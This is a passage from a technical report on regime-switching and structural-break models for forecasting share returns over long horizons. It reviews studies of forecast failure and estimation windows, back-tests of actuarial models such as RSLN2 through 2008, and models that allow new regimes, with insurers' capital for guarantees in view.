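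Large changes can be detected much sooner, because the time required is inversely proportional to the square of their size. A fall of ten percentage points in the average annual return, which would remove most of the average return in Hardy's model, takes nine years to detect. A rise in volatility from 15% to 18% takes about four years of monthly data to detect if returns are normal and independent, or about thirteen with the fat tails and volatility clustering of Hardy's model.

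The two-point fall may also be easier to detect if the analyst knows which parameter to test. If longer turbulent spells caused it, the chance of leaving turbulence has fallen from 0.38 to 0.23, and about 42 turbulent months would be enough to show this at two standard errors. At the new frequency of turbulence, it takes around 24 years to observe that many. If a lower calm mean caused the fall, the wait is still more than 130 years. Both figures assume that the analyst can observe the regimes, so the real waits would be longer.

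### Why shifts in the mean cause forecast failure

Clements and Hendry argue more generally that unanticipated location shifts, meaning changes in the average level or growth of a series, are the main reason economic forecasts turn out much worse than a model's past fit would suggest.

They divide forecast error into seven sources, including breaks, model misspecification, and inaccurate data, and then consider which of these average zero. Leaving out a relevant variable or choosing the wrong number of lags makes forecasts less precise, but the errors cancel over time as long as the omitted terms vary around a constant average. The model was similarly imprecise when it was fitted, so the forecaster already knows roughly how large the errors will be. A location shift instead moves every later error in the same direction.

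Models that assume a series returns to a fixed average are especially vulnerable to a new regime, because they keep forecasting a return to the old average after the true one has changed. Regime-switching models do the same because of the λʰ term in Hamilton's formula.

Some of this reasoning also applies to share returns. Hardy's fit and the Academy's divide the months very differently, yet each reproduces the average return of its own sample, so an analyst who chooses the wrong division may still have a good central forecast. But Clements and Hendry judge forecasts mainly by mean squared error, and they find that changes in a series' dynamics may have no noticeable effect on that measure. Such changes can matter a great deal for a guarantee. For example, halving both switching probabilities in Hardy's model doubled the chance of a ten-year loss.

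Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, distinguish two ways a long-run average can move. In the autoregression yₜ = γ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, the long-run average is γ / (1 − ρ), which shifts directly when γ changes and indirectly when the persistence ρ changes. The fall caused by longer turbulent spells is an indirect shift, so looking only for a change in the regimes' means would miss it.

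They also show that describing a break well does not guarantee a good forecast. They fitted a simple autoregression to monthly UK output in 2019 and 2020, including the collapse during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and then forecast output one month ahead up to June 2022. The fit was very poor, but the forecasts were good. Adding seven indicator variables for the lockdown months made the fit excellent and the forecasts bad. Without these variables, the collapse had pushed the estimate of the autoregressive coefficient ρ towards one, so the forecasts started from the latest value instead of returning to an old average.

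This kind of adaptability is useful for output or unemployment, where the latest value is a good guide to the next, but not for share returns. Last year's return, taken as an estimate of the new average, has a standard error of 15 points, so an analyst who used it to avoid a two-point bias would make the forecast much worse.

### When the correct regimes do not help

Forecasts from a regime-switching model can be poor even without a structural break and even if the model is exactly right. Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, studied exchange rates, for which these models usually fit past data well but forecast no better than a random walk. They showed mathematically, for a simple switching model, that a small error rate in predicting the next regime is enough to cancel the advantage of knowing the correct model.

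Hardy's model can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a forecaster predicts which regime will apply next month, uses that regime's mean as the forecast, and is wrong with probability q. Each wrong choice adds (μ₁ − μ₂)² to the squared error, so the average addition is q(μ₁ − μ₂)². A forecaster who ignores regimes and always uses the overall mean adds π₁π₂(μ₁ − μ₂)² instead. Choosing a regime is therefore better only if

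q < π₁π₂ = 0.905 × 0.095 = 8.6%

A forecaster who knows today's regime for certain does best to predict that it will continue. That prediction is wrong 4% of the time after a calm month and 38% of the time after a turbulent one, or 7.2% overall. The margin is 1.4 percentage points, which would disappear if the forecaster mistook 2% of calm months for turbulent ones.

Weighting the two regimes' means by their probabilities is better than choosing one of them. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) reports a dramatic improvement when forecasts allow for uncertainty about the states. But in Hardy's model, even perfect weights improve little on forecasting the overall mean. Knowing today's regime lowers the mean squared error by 1.6% for next month and by 0.2% for the third month ahead.

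Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, tested Dacco and Satchell's result on a wider range of models. They simulated series from switching models similar to Hamilton's model of US output, then compared forecasts from a fitted switching model with those from an ordinary autoregression. The switching model reduced the average absolute error by at most 12%, and the gain almost disappeared by the eighth period. On average, errors in predicting future regimes accounted for about 60% of the total forecast error, and errors in estimating the parameters accounted for 10% to 15%.

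Uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing to the forecast error in the simulations, but it would contribute more for shares. The simulated regimes' means were almost three standard deviations apart or more, so one observation was usually enough to identify the regime. In Hardy's model of shares, the gap is less than one standard deviation of a calm month's returns. No forecaster can entirely remove the largest source of error in the simulations, because even one who knows today's regime cannot know when it will end.

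Dacco and Satchell also conclude that mean squared error is the wrong way to judge such models. This matters to insurers because the second regime barely improves the central forecast, but it raised the cost of the worst 2% of outcomes on the ten-year guarantee by about half.

### Breaks that look like persistence

The breaks discussed so far came after the model was fitted. A break inside the sample affects the model's estimates, usually by making the series look more persistent than it is. A two-regime model can fit a single permanent change in volatility as one long spell in each regime, as happened with the Great Moderation.

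*Long Memory and Structural Change* (Diebold and Inoue, 1999) shows that rare switches can also be mistaken for long memory. In a series with long memory, the correlation between distant observations fades as a power of the time between them, much more slowly than the geometric decay of a Markov chain. Diebold and Inoue prove that a switching process looks like long memory if the chance of a switch shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, so that the data always contain only a few switches. They use this shrinking chance as a thought experiment about what limited data can show, and do not suggest that actual switching rates depend on the sample size.

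They then simulated 10,000 series from each of several two-regime models, none of which has true long memory, and applied a standard test. With 500 observations and a 0.99 probability of staying in either regime, the test found long memory in 91% of the series. With a staying probability of 0.95, it found long memory in 46% of series with 500 observations but only 17% of those with 4,000, because a longer series contains enough switches to show that the correlations fade. The test also finds long memory somewhat too often even without regime switches, as it did in 13% of the 500-observation series simulated with almost no breaks.

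Diebold and Inoue warn against calling such long memory "spurious". If a few breaks and long memory produce the same data, they argue, both may be labels for one phenomenon, and long memory may be a convenient way to forecast it. That is reasonable for short horizons, but over decades the descriptions give different forecasts. Suppose volatility has recently risen. If the change is permanent, the whole increase remains after thirty years. In a Markov chain with a monthly λ of 0.98, less than 0.1% of it remains. With strong long memory, in which correlations decay in proportion to the time lag raised to the power −0.2, the correlation at a lag of thirty years is still about half the correlation at one year.

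The same confusion may affect the two fits to the S&P 500. A shift in the usual level of volatility during the longer sample could explain the rise in λ from 0.58 in Hardy's estimates to 0.83 in the Academy's, but so could rival peaks in the likelihood. Higher persistence raises the long-run variance, so an unmodelled break in the past widens the forecast and gives an insurer some accidental protection against the next break.

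### How much old data to keep

An analyst who suspects a break could estimate the model from recent years only, which reduces the bias but increases the sampling error. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often better to keep some data from before a break, even when the date of the break is known.

Suppose the mean fell ten years ago, after 44 years at its old level. If the estimation window contains v years in total, of which v − 10 are from before the break, the mean squared error of the estimated mean is

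[δ (v − 10) / v]² + σ² / v

The first term is the squared bias, which rises as the window extends further back, and the second is the sampling variance, which falls. The table shows the square root of their sum in percentage points a year, with σ at 15%.

| Data used | Mean fell by 2 points | Mean fell by 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 years | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Last 15 years | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Last 30 years | 3.0 | 4.8 |
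| All 54 years | 2.6 | 5.3 |

If the mean falls by two points at the break, the best estimate of the new mean uses all the data, even though four fifths of it predate the break. If the mean falls by six points, the best window is about 15 years, which still includes five from before the break. The forecast horizon h does not affect this choice, because it multiplies any error in the mean, whether the error comes from bias or from sampling.

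Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, work out when a forecast from the whole sample is at least as accurate as one from the post-break data alone. For a simple change in the mean, their condition becomes

T τ (1 − τ) (δ/σ)² ≤ 1

where T is the number of years of data and τ is the share of them before the break. In the example with 44 and ten years, the fall would have to be larger than 5.3 points a year before dropping all the old data paid off. For a two-point fall, T would have to exceed 225 years even with the break exactly in the middle, where it is easiest to measure. If the date of the break is unknown, the fall may have to be up to three times as large, because the analyst may cut the data in the wrong place.

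Finding the date of a break is difficult in practice. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 observations and a large break after the 75th, a standard method placed the break at the 62nd on average. Estimating the date and using mainly the later data worked well when the break was large, but when it was small, it was better to average the forecasts from many different windows without estimating the date.

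They also find that old data are more useful if volatility was lower before the break, because calmer years give a more precise estimate of the mean. If only volatility has changed, the analyst should estimate the mean from the whole sample but volatility from recent data. This suggests using different windows for different parameters, since a decade or so of monthly returns can reveal a change in volatility, while a change in the mean would take centuries to detect.

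A short window is particularly risky for a regime-switching model. Ten years of data contain about 11 turbulent months at Hardy's long-run rate, and the model would have to estimate the turbulent regime's mean, its volatility and the chance of leaving it from those months. If the window fell in a long calm period, the model could have no true turbulent regime.

### The case for a wide turbulent regime

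Ang and Timmermann argue that regime-switching models can approximate more complicated processes well even when the true process is unknown, so defenders of these models can accept that regimes other than the fitted ones are possible. On this view, the turbulent regime represents bad conditions in general, and its wide distribution gives some probability to events that the data do not contain.

This is an advantage over a single-regime model. The two-regime model implies a monthly fall of 25% about once in 900 years, compared with about once in 400 million years under Hardy's lognormal fit. The second regime helps even when a break is unrelated to turbulence. In the earlier example of a $100 guarantee, capital set at CTE 98 from the two-regime model would cover 73% of what the insurer needed after the mean fell by two points a year, compared with 48% from the single-regime model.

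The protection is weaker if the new conditions last. Hardy's turbulent regime can account for a month of extreme returns, but it has a 38% chance of ending each month, so only about one turbulent spell in 60,000 would last two years. During several years of high volatility, an insurer's model would correctly classify each month as turbulent but keep forecasting an early return to calm.

The wide regime raises the probability of a slow decline even less. Ten years of the stagnation described earlier, at −0.5% a month, would leave a fund at about 55% of its starting value. The two-regime model gives a decade that bad a probability well below 0.1%, which is several times the single-regime figure but still far too small to affect the capital an insurer would hold.

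## How regime-switching forecasts have turned out

The crash of 2008 directly tested how much protection a turbulent regime provides. In 2006 Hardy, Freeland and Till had used S&P 500 returns from January 1956 to September 2004 to estimate several models that actuaries favoured for setting insurers' capital. After the crash, Freeland and colleagues used those estimates to forecast the 51 months to December 2008. One unit invested at the start of that period was worth 0.8819 at the end, including dividends. The table shows each model's probability of a result at least that bad.

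| Model | Probability | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-switching GARCH | 6.24% | 16 periods |
| RSLN2 | 5.65% | 18 periods |
| Lognormal | 3.43% | 29 periods |
| GARCH | 2.95% | 34 periods |
| Mixture ARCH | 1.38% | 73 periods |
| Drawdown model | 0.75% | 134 periods |

Models with persistent regimes produced the two best results and also the worst. Fit to past data was a poor guide to the ranking. Wong and Chan, who proposed the mixture ARCH model, had found that it matched the skew and fat tails of historical returns better than RSLN2 did. The mixture ARCH model may have done badly here because its regimes are independent from month to month, so it rarely produces long runs of bad months.

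### What one crash can show

A single outcome can be strong evidence against a model that assigned it a probability near zero, but it does little to distinguish models that assigned it similar probabilities. Suppose an actuary considered RSLN2 and the lognormal model equally likely before the test. Learning only that the result was this bad would raise the probability of RSLN2 from 50% to 62%. If the actuary were instead comparing RSLN2 with the drawdown model, again starting at 50% each, the same information would cut the drawdown model's probability to 12%.

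Even this evidence is weakened by the choice of period, because Freeland and colleagues ended the test in December 2008 on account of the market having just crashed. The years 1956 to 2008 contain twelve separate 51-month periods, and a tester could have picked the worst of them. If the periods are independent, the chance that at least one would be this bad is about 50% under RSLN2, 34% under the lognormal model and 9% under the drawdown model, so only the drawdown model looks doubtful on this test.

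The data period mattered as much as the type of model. Hardy's original RSLN2 estimates, which leave out the falls of 2000 to 2002, imply a probability of about 3.3% for the same outcome, slightly less than the plain lognormal model gave with the later data.

### Why the model with a built-in recovery did worst

US shares were still well below their 2000 peak in September 2004, so the drawdown model's recovery effect raised its expected return above average from the start. The market then rose at a fairly normal pace, with an investment of 1 growing to about 1.40 by the end of 2007. That is 0.86% a month, close to the 0.9% in Hardy's lognormal fit. Yet the actual value was above the drawdown model's median in only two of the 51 months, November and December 2004, so the forecast was already too high before the crash.

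The crash made the error much larger. The market's log returns were −8.8% in June 2008, −9.3% in September, −18.4% in October and −7.4% in November. In the drawdown model, each of these falls raises the expected return for the following month, which makes such a run of losses less likely than in RSLN2. Freeland and colleagues tentatively suggest that the poor result may be connected with the model's residuals, which did not appear normally distributed.

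The test also ended at an especially bad time for a model of this kind, just before US shares returned 26% in 2009. The drawdown model fit the Academy's data to 2022 better than RSLN2 did. The 2008 result is good evidence against counting on a recovery within a few years, as an insurer does when it uses this model for a guarantee with a fixed maturity date. It is much weaker evidence about whether markets eventually recover.

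### Forecasts of the average

There are far more short-horizon forecasts to judge, and the record of point forecasts, which give a single expected value, is poor. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* says that these forecasts "have, by and large, disappointed". Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, cite studies of exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices in which simple benchmarks often did better. Dacco and Satchell had traced the problem to errors in predicting the next regime, while Boot and Pick look at how the forecast uses past data.

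An ordinary switching forecast is a weighted average of all past observations, with weights

wₜ = Σᵢ Pr(next regime is i) × Pr(sₜ = i | all data) / Σᵤ Pr(sᵤ = i | all data)

If the regimes were known, the forecast would use only observations from the regime that applies next. If only five of 50 observations come from that regime, their average has a sampling variance of one fifth of the noise variance, so the forecast's mean squared error is 1.2 times the noise variance. If the two regimes had the same mean, averaging all 50 observations would lower this to 1.02 times, a reduction of 15%. If the means differ, observations from the other regime add bias, and the best weight on them is smaller. With equal volatilities, the best weights reduce the mean squared error, compared with using only the five, by 2.7% when the means are one standard deviation apart and by 0.8% when they are two apart.

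In practice the regimes are uncertain, which changes the best weights. Boot and Pick give a simple formula for two regimes in a long sample, assuming that every observation is equally hard to classify:

wₜ = (1/T) [1 + (p* − p̄)(pₜ − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄) − u)]

Here pₜ is the probability that observation t came from the second regime, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, p* is the probability that the second regime applies next, and u = pₜ(1 − pₜ) measures the uncertainty. Setting u to zero gives the ordinary forecast. Counting an uncertain observation as partly one regime and partly the other moves the two estimated means closer together, so the weights need to distinguish more sharply between the regimes to correct for this. In Boot and Pick's calculations for 100 observations, the correction lowers the mean squared error by up to 11%.

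They also conclude that the gain remains no matter how long the sample is. That conclusion depends on treating the regime probabilities as given, but in practice forecasters estimate them from the same data as the means. If the model is correct and its parameters are known, the ordinary forecast is already the best possible. In real applications, the gain must therefore come from errors in the estimates or in the model.

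Boot and Pick tested the new weights in simulations that re-estimate the model each time. With 200 observations, equal volatilities, regimes that are hard to identify and means three standard deviations apart, the weights reduced the mean squared error by 15%. When the means were one standard deviation apart, the weights increased the error by up to 1%. The means in Hardy's model of shares are slightly closer than that, so the weights would probably not improve forecasts of share returns.

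### The middle regime

Boot and Pick forecast US output, where the regimes are further apart, one quarter ahead for 124 quarters from 1983 to 2014. Every quarter they re-estimated a range of switching models and used the one with the best record up to then, which always had three regimes. They chose the benchmark, an ordinary autoregression, in the same way. The table shows how much higher or lower the mean squared error was than the benchmark's, using whichever of their weighting methods was most accurate over the whole period.

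| Period | Ordinary switching forecast | New weights | Average probability of the middle regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | −15% | −24% | 65% |
| 1993–2003 | +9% | +8% | 83% |
| 2003–2014 | +2% | −1% | 84% |
| All 124 quarters | 0% | −4% | – |

The last column may explain why the results differ so much between decades. If the next quarter is in the middle regime, and the other two regimes lie about equally far above and below it, the biases from including their observations cancel. The best forecast then gives every observation the same weight, just as a model without regimes would. Many published tests covered the Great Moderation, when the economy was mostly in the middle regime and a switching model could improve little on one without regimes.

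This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it also means they offer little help in ordinary times. The 4% gain over the autoregression across the whole period is not statistically significant, but the improvement over the ordinary switching forecast is. Cavicchioli (2024), in *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions*, extended the weights to models of several series and found that the weighted forecasts were again more accurate than ordinary switching forecasts.

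### Forecasts of volatility and large losses

Regime-switching models have a better record with volatility, which is much easier to predict than returns. In Chaudhary's test on hourly euro–dollar data from 2021 to 2025, the volatility forecasts had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the outcomes, while the return forecasts had a correlation of only 0.025. The volatility forecasts were only slightly better than those of an ordinary GARCH model, but the improvement was far too consistent across 31,152 hours to be due to chance.

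Insurers need to forecast the whole distribution of returns, especially its left tail. *Forecasting risk with Markov-switching GARCH models* (Ardia, Bluteau and colleagues, 2018) compared switching and single-regime GARCH models on a large scale. For share returns over one day, one week and ten days, the switching models gave more accurate forecasts of value at risk, the loss that only a small, fixed share of outcomes should exceed, and of the conditional tail expectation (CTE), the average loss beyond that level. Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters further improved the left-tail forecasts.

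The advantage may not last at longer horizons. *Forecasting Stock Market Volatility with Regime-Switching GARCH Models* tested forecasts of US share volatility at horizons from one day to one month. Switching models did best at short horizons, but beyond one week, single-regime GARCH models in which price falls raise volatility more than gains do tended to forecast better. Insurers therefore use regime-switching models at horizons hundreds of times longer than those at which the models have performed well.

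### Volatility forecasts during COVID-19

*Improving S&P 500 Volatility Forecasting through Regime-Switching Methods* (Blake, Gandhi and Jakkula, 2025) calculates daily volatility from five-minute returns between May 2014 and May 2025, a period in which the pandemic tested volatility models with a sudden shock. Its benchmark is the standard HAR model, which predicts volatility from its level over the past day, week and month. Its Markov version of HAR fits a separate equation in each regime and weights the forecasts by the regimes' probabilities.

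Every model was retrained on the latest 441 trading days. The data for the pandemic test start in May 2018, so its first forecasts probably fall in late February 2020, just as the crash began. The table shows how Markov switching changed the mean squared error in the main test and in four other tests that used each day's forecast as an input to the next.

| | Before COVID-19 | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
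| Main test | −8% | +2% | −11% |
| Past volatility only, 5 days ahead | 0% | −4% | −2% |
| Past volatility only, 10 days ahead | 0% | −5% | −3% |
| Past volatility and VIX, 5 days ahead | −1% | +9% | −4% |
| Past volatility and VIX, 10 days ahead | 0% | −3% | −2% |

In the main test, switching helped before and after the pandemic but was slightly worse during it. Blake and colleagues suggest that the Markov model adapts too slowly to abrupt changes. But switching reduced the error during the pandemic in three of the other four rows.

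Regimes seem to explain only part of the gains in calmer periods. The switching model in the main test also used the VIX and measures of jumps and extreme returns, which the standard HAR model lacks. Over the full eleven years, adding these inputs to a model without regimes lowered the error by about 6%. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that regimes improved on that model only marginally. In the other four tests, where both models had the same inputs, the gains before and after the pandemic were at most 4%.

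The study's preferred method groups periods by how volatility responds to the inputs, without a Markov chain. It had the lowest error in all three periods of the main test. But its ten-day forecasts using the VIX did badly during the pandemic, the kind of period when an insurer most needs them, with a mean squared error two and a half times that of the standard model.

### Return forecasts during COVID-19

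*Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence* (Aarab, 2020) reports much larger gains when forecasting share returns, using a state that investors can observe. The market is in a down state when the ten-year Treasury yield is below the three-month rate, and in an up state otherwise. The model predicts next month's return from an index of 16 financial and economic variables, and the index's effect differs between the states. Aarab used monthly data starting in 1950 and made forecasts from January 1980 to September 2020, each using only earlier data.

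An investor using the forecasts could put up to 150% of the portfolio in shares. After trading costs, this investor would have paid 5.5% a year to use them instead of the historical average return. Forecasts from the same index without the two states were worth 0.5% a year, and buying and holding shares was worth 1.5%. One dollar grew to $325 with the state-dependent forecasts and to $102 with buying and holding.

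The yield curve inverted in late 2019 and again in early 2020, so the study's investor cut the holding of shares before and during the crash. The holding was below 10% by September 2020, when the study ends. The S&P 500 rose by more than a tenth in the next three months. The yield curve was also inverted from late 2022 until late 2024, while US shares rose by about half, so an inversion is not a reliable warning that shares will fall.

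The forty years of monthly forecasts provide limited evidence because the gain over the historical average was much larger in recessions, and the period included only six in the US. The gain was 18.7 percentage points a year in recessions and 0.9 in expansions. Aarab also chose the yield curve to define the states when economists already knew that inversions had tended to precede recessions. Because the states are observed, the results do not show that an investor could have inferred hidden regimes from returns in time to benefit.

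### A simulated market with regime breaks

With real data, analysts cannot be sure why a forecast failed. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial markets with known rules. Five of its 30 settings have regime breaks that affect the whole market at once. In these five, 50 series share a rising, stable or falling regime. The regime stays fixed for a block of time, and a Markov chain then determines the regime for the next block.

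Sun and colleagues tested 15 forecasting models, from simple autoregressions to large neural networks. In each of the five regime settings, the most accurate point forecasts came from a simple model, either an autoregression with one lag or a version of the HAR model. When regimes were persistent, the autoregression's average error was 0.636 standard deviations, compared with 0.750 for a neural network designed to handle changing conditions. The comparison somewhat favours the autoregression because the artificial returns depend on the previous return.

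The models ranked differently when forecasting the full distribution. Across the whole benchmark, the best model was usually a neural network that predicts a normal distribution with changing volatility. Under regime switching, a network that can predict a distribution with several peaks did better than this model in some settings. This agrees with results on real data, where modelling regimes improves forecasts of the distribution more than forecasts of the average.

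None of the 15 models was a Markov-switching model, so the benchmark does not show how well RSLN2 would perform. The neural networks needed more data when the setting included regime switching. They were still improving near the full 1,200 time steps, which would be a century of monthly returns. In settings with only volatility clustering or fat tails, they stopped improving after about 40% of the training data.

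### How few long periods there are

Sun and colleagues can generate any number of histories, but a real market has only one. The data behind the 2004–2008 test cover less than 49 years, enough for two separate twenty-year periods or one thirty-year period. Even a full century would contain only five separate twenty-year periods or three thirty-year periods. Starting a new twenty-year period every month gives hundreds of results, but neighbouring periods share 239 of their 240 months.

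Sixty years of returns contain only three independent twenty-year periods, too few to show whether a forecast's tail is right. If a model's 5th percentile for twenty-year returns is correct, all three periods would end above it 86% of the time. If the model's mean were two percentage points a year too high, the true chance of a return below that percentile would be 15%, and all three would still end above it 61% of the time. Three results above the 5th percentile are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the correct model as under the wrong one.

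Data from other countries help less than the number of countries suggests, because share markets tend to move together. If every pair of markets had a correlation of 0.5, within the range Ang and Bekaert estimated for US and British shares, the average return across ten countries would be only as precise as an average across about 1.8 independent markets.

Hardy's S&P 500 estimates use data to the end of 1999, so they can be compared with results over the following ten and twenty years. The table shows the value of one unit invested at that date, including dividends.

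| | Actual value | Model's median | Probability of a result that low |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 0.91 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| After 20 years | 3.2 | 10 | 5% |

These results are poor for the model, but they reflect little more than one bad decade. The forecast began near the peak of the technology boom, and results in the second ten years were close to the model's median. The 2004–2008 test falls within the first ten years, so it is not separate evidence. The twenty-year result could be bad luck, since a correct model would produce one this poor one time in twenty. If the true mean was two percentage points a year lower than Hardy's estimate, the probability would rise to about 14%.

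Claims about returns over twenty or thirty years therefore rest mostly on the models and on the assumption that the monthly behaviour they describe will continue. Almost no forecasting record supports these claims. The first thirty-year forecast from Hardy's estimates can be checked at the end of 2029, and it will add only one observation, which overlaps with the two in the table.

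## Models that allow regimes never seen before

A forecaster who doubts that monthly returns will behave the same way for decades can use a model in which the simulated series occasionally enters a regime with a mean and volatility it has never had before. The forecaster must then assume how often new regimes arrive and what they look like, and a few decades of returns contain little evidence on either.

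### A chain that never returns

*Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) represents breaks with a hidden Markov chain that can only move forwards. In each period the series either stays in regime i, with probability pᵢ, or moves to regime i + 1. Hamilton's filter and the Gibbs sampler still work, with most transition probabilities fixed at zero.

The restriction makes estimation easier. Seven regimes need only six transition probabilities, compared with 42 in an ordinary Markov chain, and they cannot swap labels because they come in a fixed order. However, the analyst has to estimate each regime's parameters from a single spell. If turbulence recurs, a change-point model treats every turbulent spell as new, so earlier spells do not help to estimate later ones.

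If the number of breaks is fixed, the chain never leaves its last regime, so the model forecasts no future breaks, however many it fits to past data. For the volatility of US output, a model with one break would set the probability of staying in the calm state to exactly 1, whereas McConnell and Perez Quiros estimated it at 0.99.

### Drawing the next regime from a common distribution

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, a paper published in its final form in 2006, removed this limitation. In their model, each regime has its own autoregression, yₜ = αⱼ + ρⱼyₜ₋₁ + σⱼεₜ, but the parameters of all the regimes come from common distributions:

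(αⱼ, ρⱼ) ~ normal(b, B),  1/σⱼ² ~ gamma(v, d),  pⱼ ~ beta(a, c)

The analyst estimates these distributions along with the regimes. The more past regimes differed from each other, the larger the estimated spread B and the more uncertain the next regime. When B is small, the next regime will probably resemble past ones. An ordinary regime-switching model is the special case in which the common distribution consists of a few points, so the same regimes recur.

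A forecast then takes these steps:

1. Assume K past breaks and run a Gibbs sampler on the data. Each round gives a set of break dates, the parameters of every regime, and values for b, B, v, d, a and c.
2. Take the last regime's parameters from one round. Draw its staying probability p from a beta distribution with parameters a + n and c + 1, where n is the number of months the regime has lasted so far.
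3. Move forward month by month. The regime ends in month j of the forecast with probability pʲ⁻¹(1 − p).
4. When it ends, draw the new regime's parameters from the common distributions, including its own staying probability. Continue to the horizon, allowing further breaks.
5. Repeat for many rounds, then for other values of K, and weight the results by the posterior probability of each K.

Pesaran and colleagues set out steps 3 and 4 as separate scenarios with zero, one, two or more breaks and weight each scenario by its probability. Simulating the break dates gives the same weights and is simpler, because two breaks can fall in 1,770 pairs of months over five years.

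They tested the method on the three-month US Treasury bill rate. Using data from July 1947 to December 1997, they estimated an 82% probability of six past breaks and an 18% probability of seven. They then forecast the next 60 months. The root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for estimates from the full sample and 2.00 for a five-year rolling window. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution about two thirds of the time when the model did not allow new breaks, and never when it did.

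This is close to a single test, because all 60 forecasts start from December 1997 and interest rates change little from month to month. The averages of the common distribution imply a long-run rate of about 3.4%, or 0.19 / (1 − 0.944), while the actual rate at the end of 1997 was around 5%. A break in the model therefore tended to lower the forecast, which may have helped its accuracy because rates happened to fall steeply after 2000.

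Over longer horizons, a new regime could also have a ρ above 1, which would make the simulated rate explode. Pesaran and colleagues fitted a second version that excludes such values. This version gave the same break dates and slightly more accurate forecasts.

### Old regimes and new ones together

Ang and Timmermann note that a model can combine recurring regimes with new ones. The infinite hidden Markov model does this without fixing the number of regimes in advance. In its standard form, the probabilities for the next month depend on a count of past moves. If nᵢ months in regime i have been followed by another month, and nᵢⱼ of those next months were in regime j, then

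Pr(known regime j next) = (nᵢⱼ + αβⱼ) / (nᵢ + α)

Pr(new regime next) = αβ₀ / (nᵢ + α)

Here βⱼ is regime j's share in the chain as a whole, β₀ is the share reserved for regimes that have not yet occurred, and α sets how much weight these overall shares get relative to regime i's own record. A new regime draws its parameters from a common distribution, as before, and the series can return to it later.

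Suppose α is 1 and β₀ is 0.2, and take the roughly 478 calm and 50 turbulent months in Hardy's data. After a calm month, the chance that the next month starts a new regime is 0.2 / 479, equivalent to about 0.5% a year. After a turbulent month it is 0.2 / 51, equivalent to almost 5% a year, because the data include so few turbulent months. If the market stayed calm, the chance of a new regime within thirty years would be only about 11%, since each further calm month makes a new regime less likely. An insurer may not want a long calm period to reduce that chance. A model with a constant rate of breaks avoids this, but cannot let old regimes return.

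*An Infinite Hidden Markov Model with GARCH for Short-Term Interest Rates* (Li and Yang, 2025) adds GARCH volatility to an infinite hidden Markov model, so that the model need not treat every gradual change in volatility as a new regime. The model forecast the distribution of US Treasury bill rates better than existing benchmark models. This result is useful for short-term rates, but it does not test forecasts over decades.

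### What future breaks add to the risk

A simple example shows why breaks matter more at long horizons. Suppose annual volatility is 15%, and each year there is a 1/15 chance that a new mean log return replaces the old one. The new mean comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two years that are s years apart have the same mean with probability (14/15)ˢ and otherwise have independent means. The covariance between their returns is therefore 9 × (14/15)ˢ, in squared percentage points, and the variance of the cumulative log return over h years is

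225h + 9 [h + 2 Σₛ (h − s)(14/15)ˢ],  with s running from 1 to h − 1

Over a thirty-year horizon, the first term is 6,750 and the second is 4,527. The standard deviation is the square root of their sum, or about 106 points.

| Years | Standard deviation without breaks | With breaks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points | 15.3 points | 2% |
| 10 | 47 | 55 | 15% |
| 20 | 67 | 83 | 24% |
| 30 | 82 | 106 | 29% |

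Uncertainty about the mean accounts for 4% of the one-year variance but 40% of the thirty-year variance. The mechanism is the same as for clusters of turbulent months, but the multiplier (1 + λ) / (1 − λ) is 29 with a yearly λ of 14/15, compared with 3.76 for Hardy's monthly regimes.

If the thirty-year return is roughly normal, breaks lower the fifth percentile of final wealth by about a third. An insurer that ignored breaks and prepared for a fifth-percentile outcome would face a 10% chance of a worse one.

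The figure of 106 assumes that the forecaster knows only the distribution that today's mean came from. If the forecaster knew that today's mean equaled the average, the thirty-year standard deviation would be 95 points. Estimating today's mean from past returns lowers the standard deviation only to 104 points, however long the record. This assumes that the forecaster revises the estimate each year by a fixed fraction of that year's forecast error. The best fraction is about 3%, which reduces the standard error of the current mean from 3 points to 2.7.

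### Breaks in a century of share returns

*How Useful are Historical Data for Forecasting the Long-Run Equity Return Distribution?* (Maheu and McCurdy, 2009) is the most direct study of breaks in the long-run distribution of share returns. It uses monthly US returns above the interest rate on safe assets from February 1885 to December 2003. Each year the method adds a submodel that assumes a break has just occurred, so it starts from a fixed prior and updates it using only later returns. Bayes' rule gives more weight to submodels that have forecast well, and the overall forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts.

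They compared this method with one that weights all past data equally and one that uses only the last ten years. The table shows each method's log marginal likelihood (higher is better), which is the sum of the log densities it gave to the monthly returns in advance.

| | One normal distribution | Mixture of two normals |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks | −1,371 | −1,241 |
| Last ten years only | −1,282 | −1,221 |
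| Breaks at an estimated rate | −1,204 | −1,192 |

Even with the more flexible mixture, the data favour breaks by a factor of about e⁴⁹. However, none of the methods without breaks allows volatile months to cluster. Most of the gap opened after 1930, and Maheu and McCurdy attribute the break they find in 1929 mainly to volatility and other features of the distribution's shape. A model with recurring turbulence might explain much of the improvement. The results are overwhelming evidence against one unchanging distribution, but they do not show that lasting breaks describe share returns better than RSLN2 does.

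The study also shows how quickly a forecaster could have recognized a change. The probability of a break in 1929 passed 50% by October 1930 and reached 76% by April 1931. The next clear breaks were in 1934, 1940 and 1969. By mid-1976, the method gave almost equal weight to breaks in 1969, 1973 and 1974. At the end of the data, the date of the last break was again unclear.

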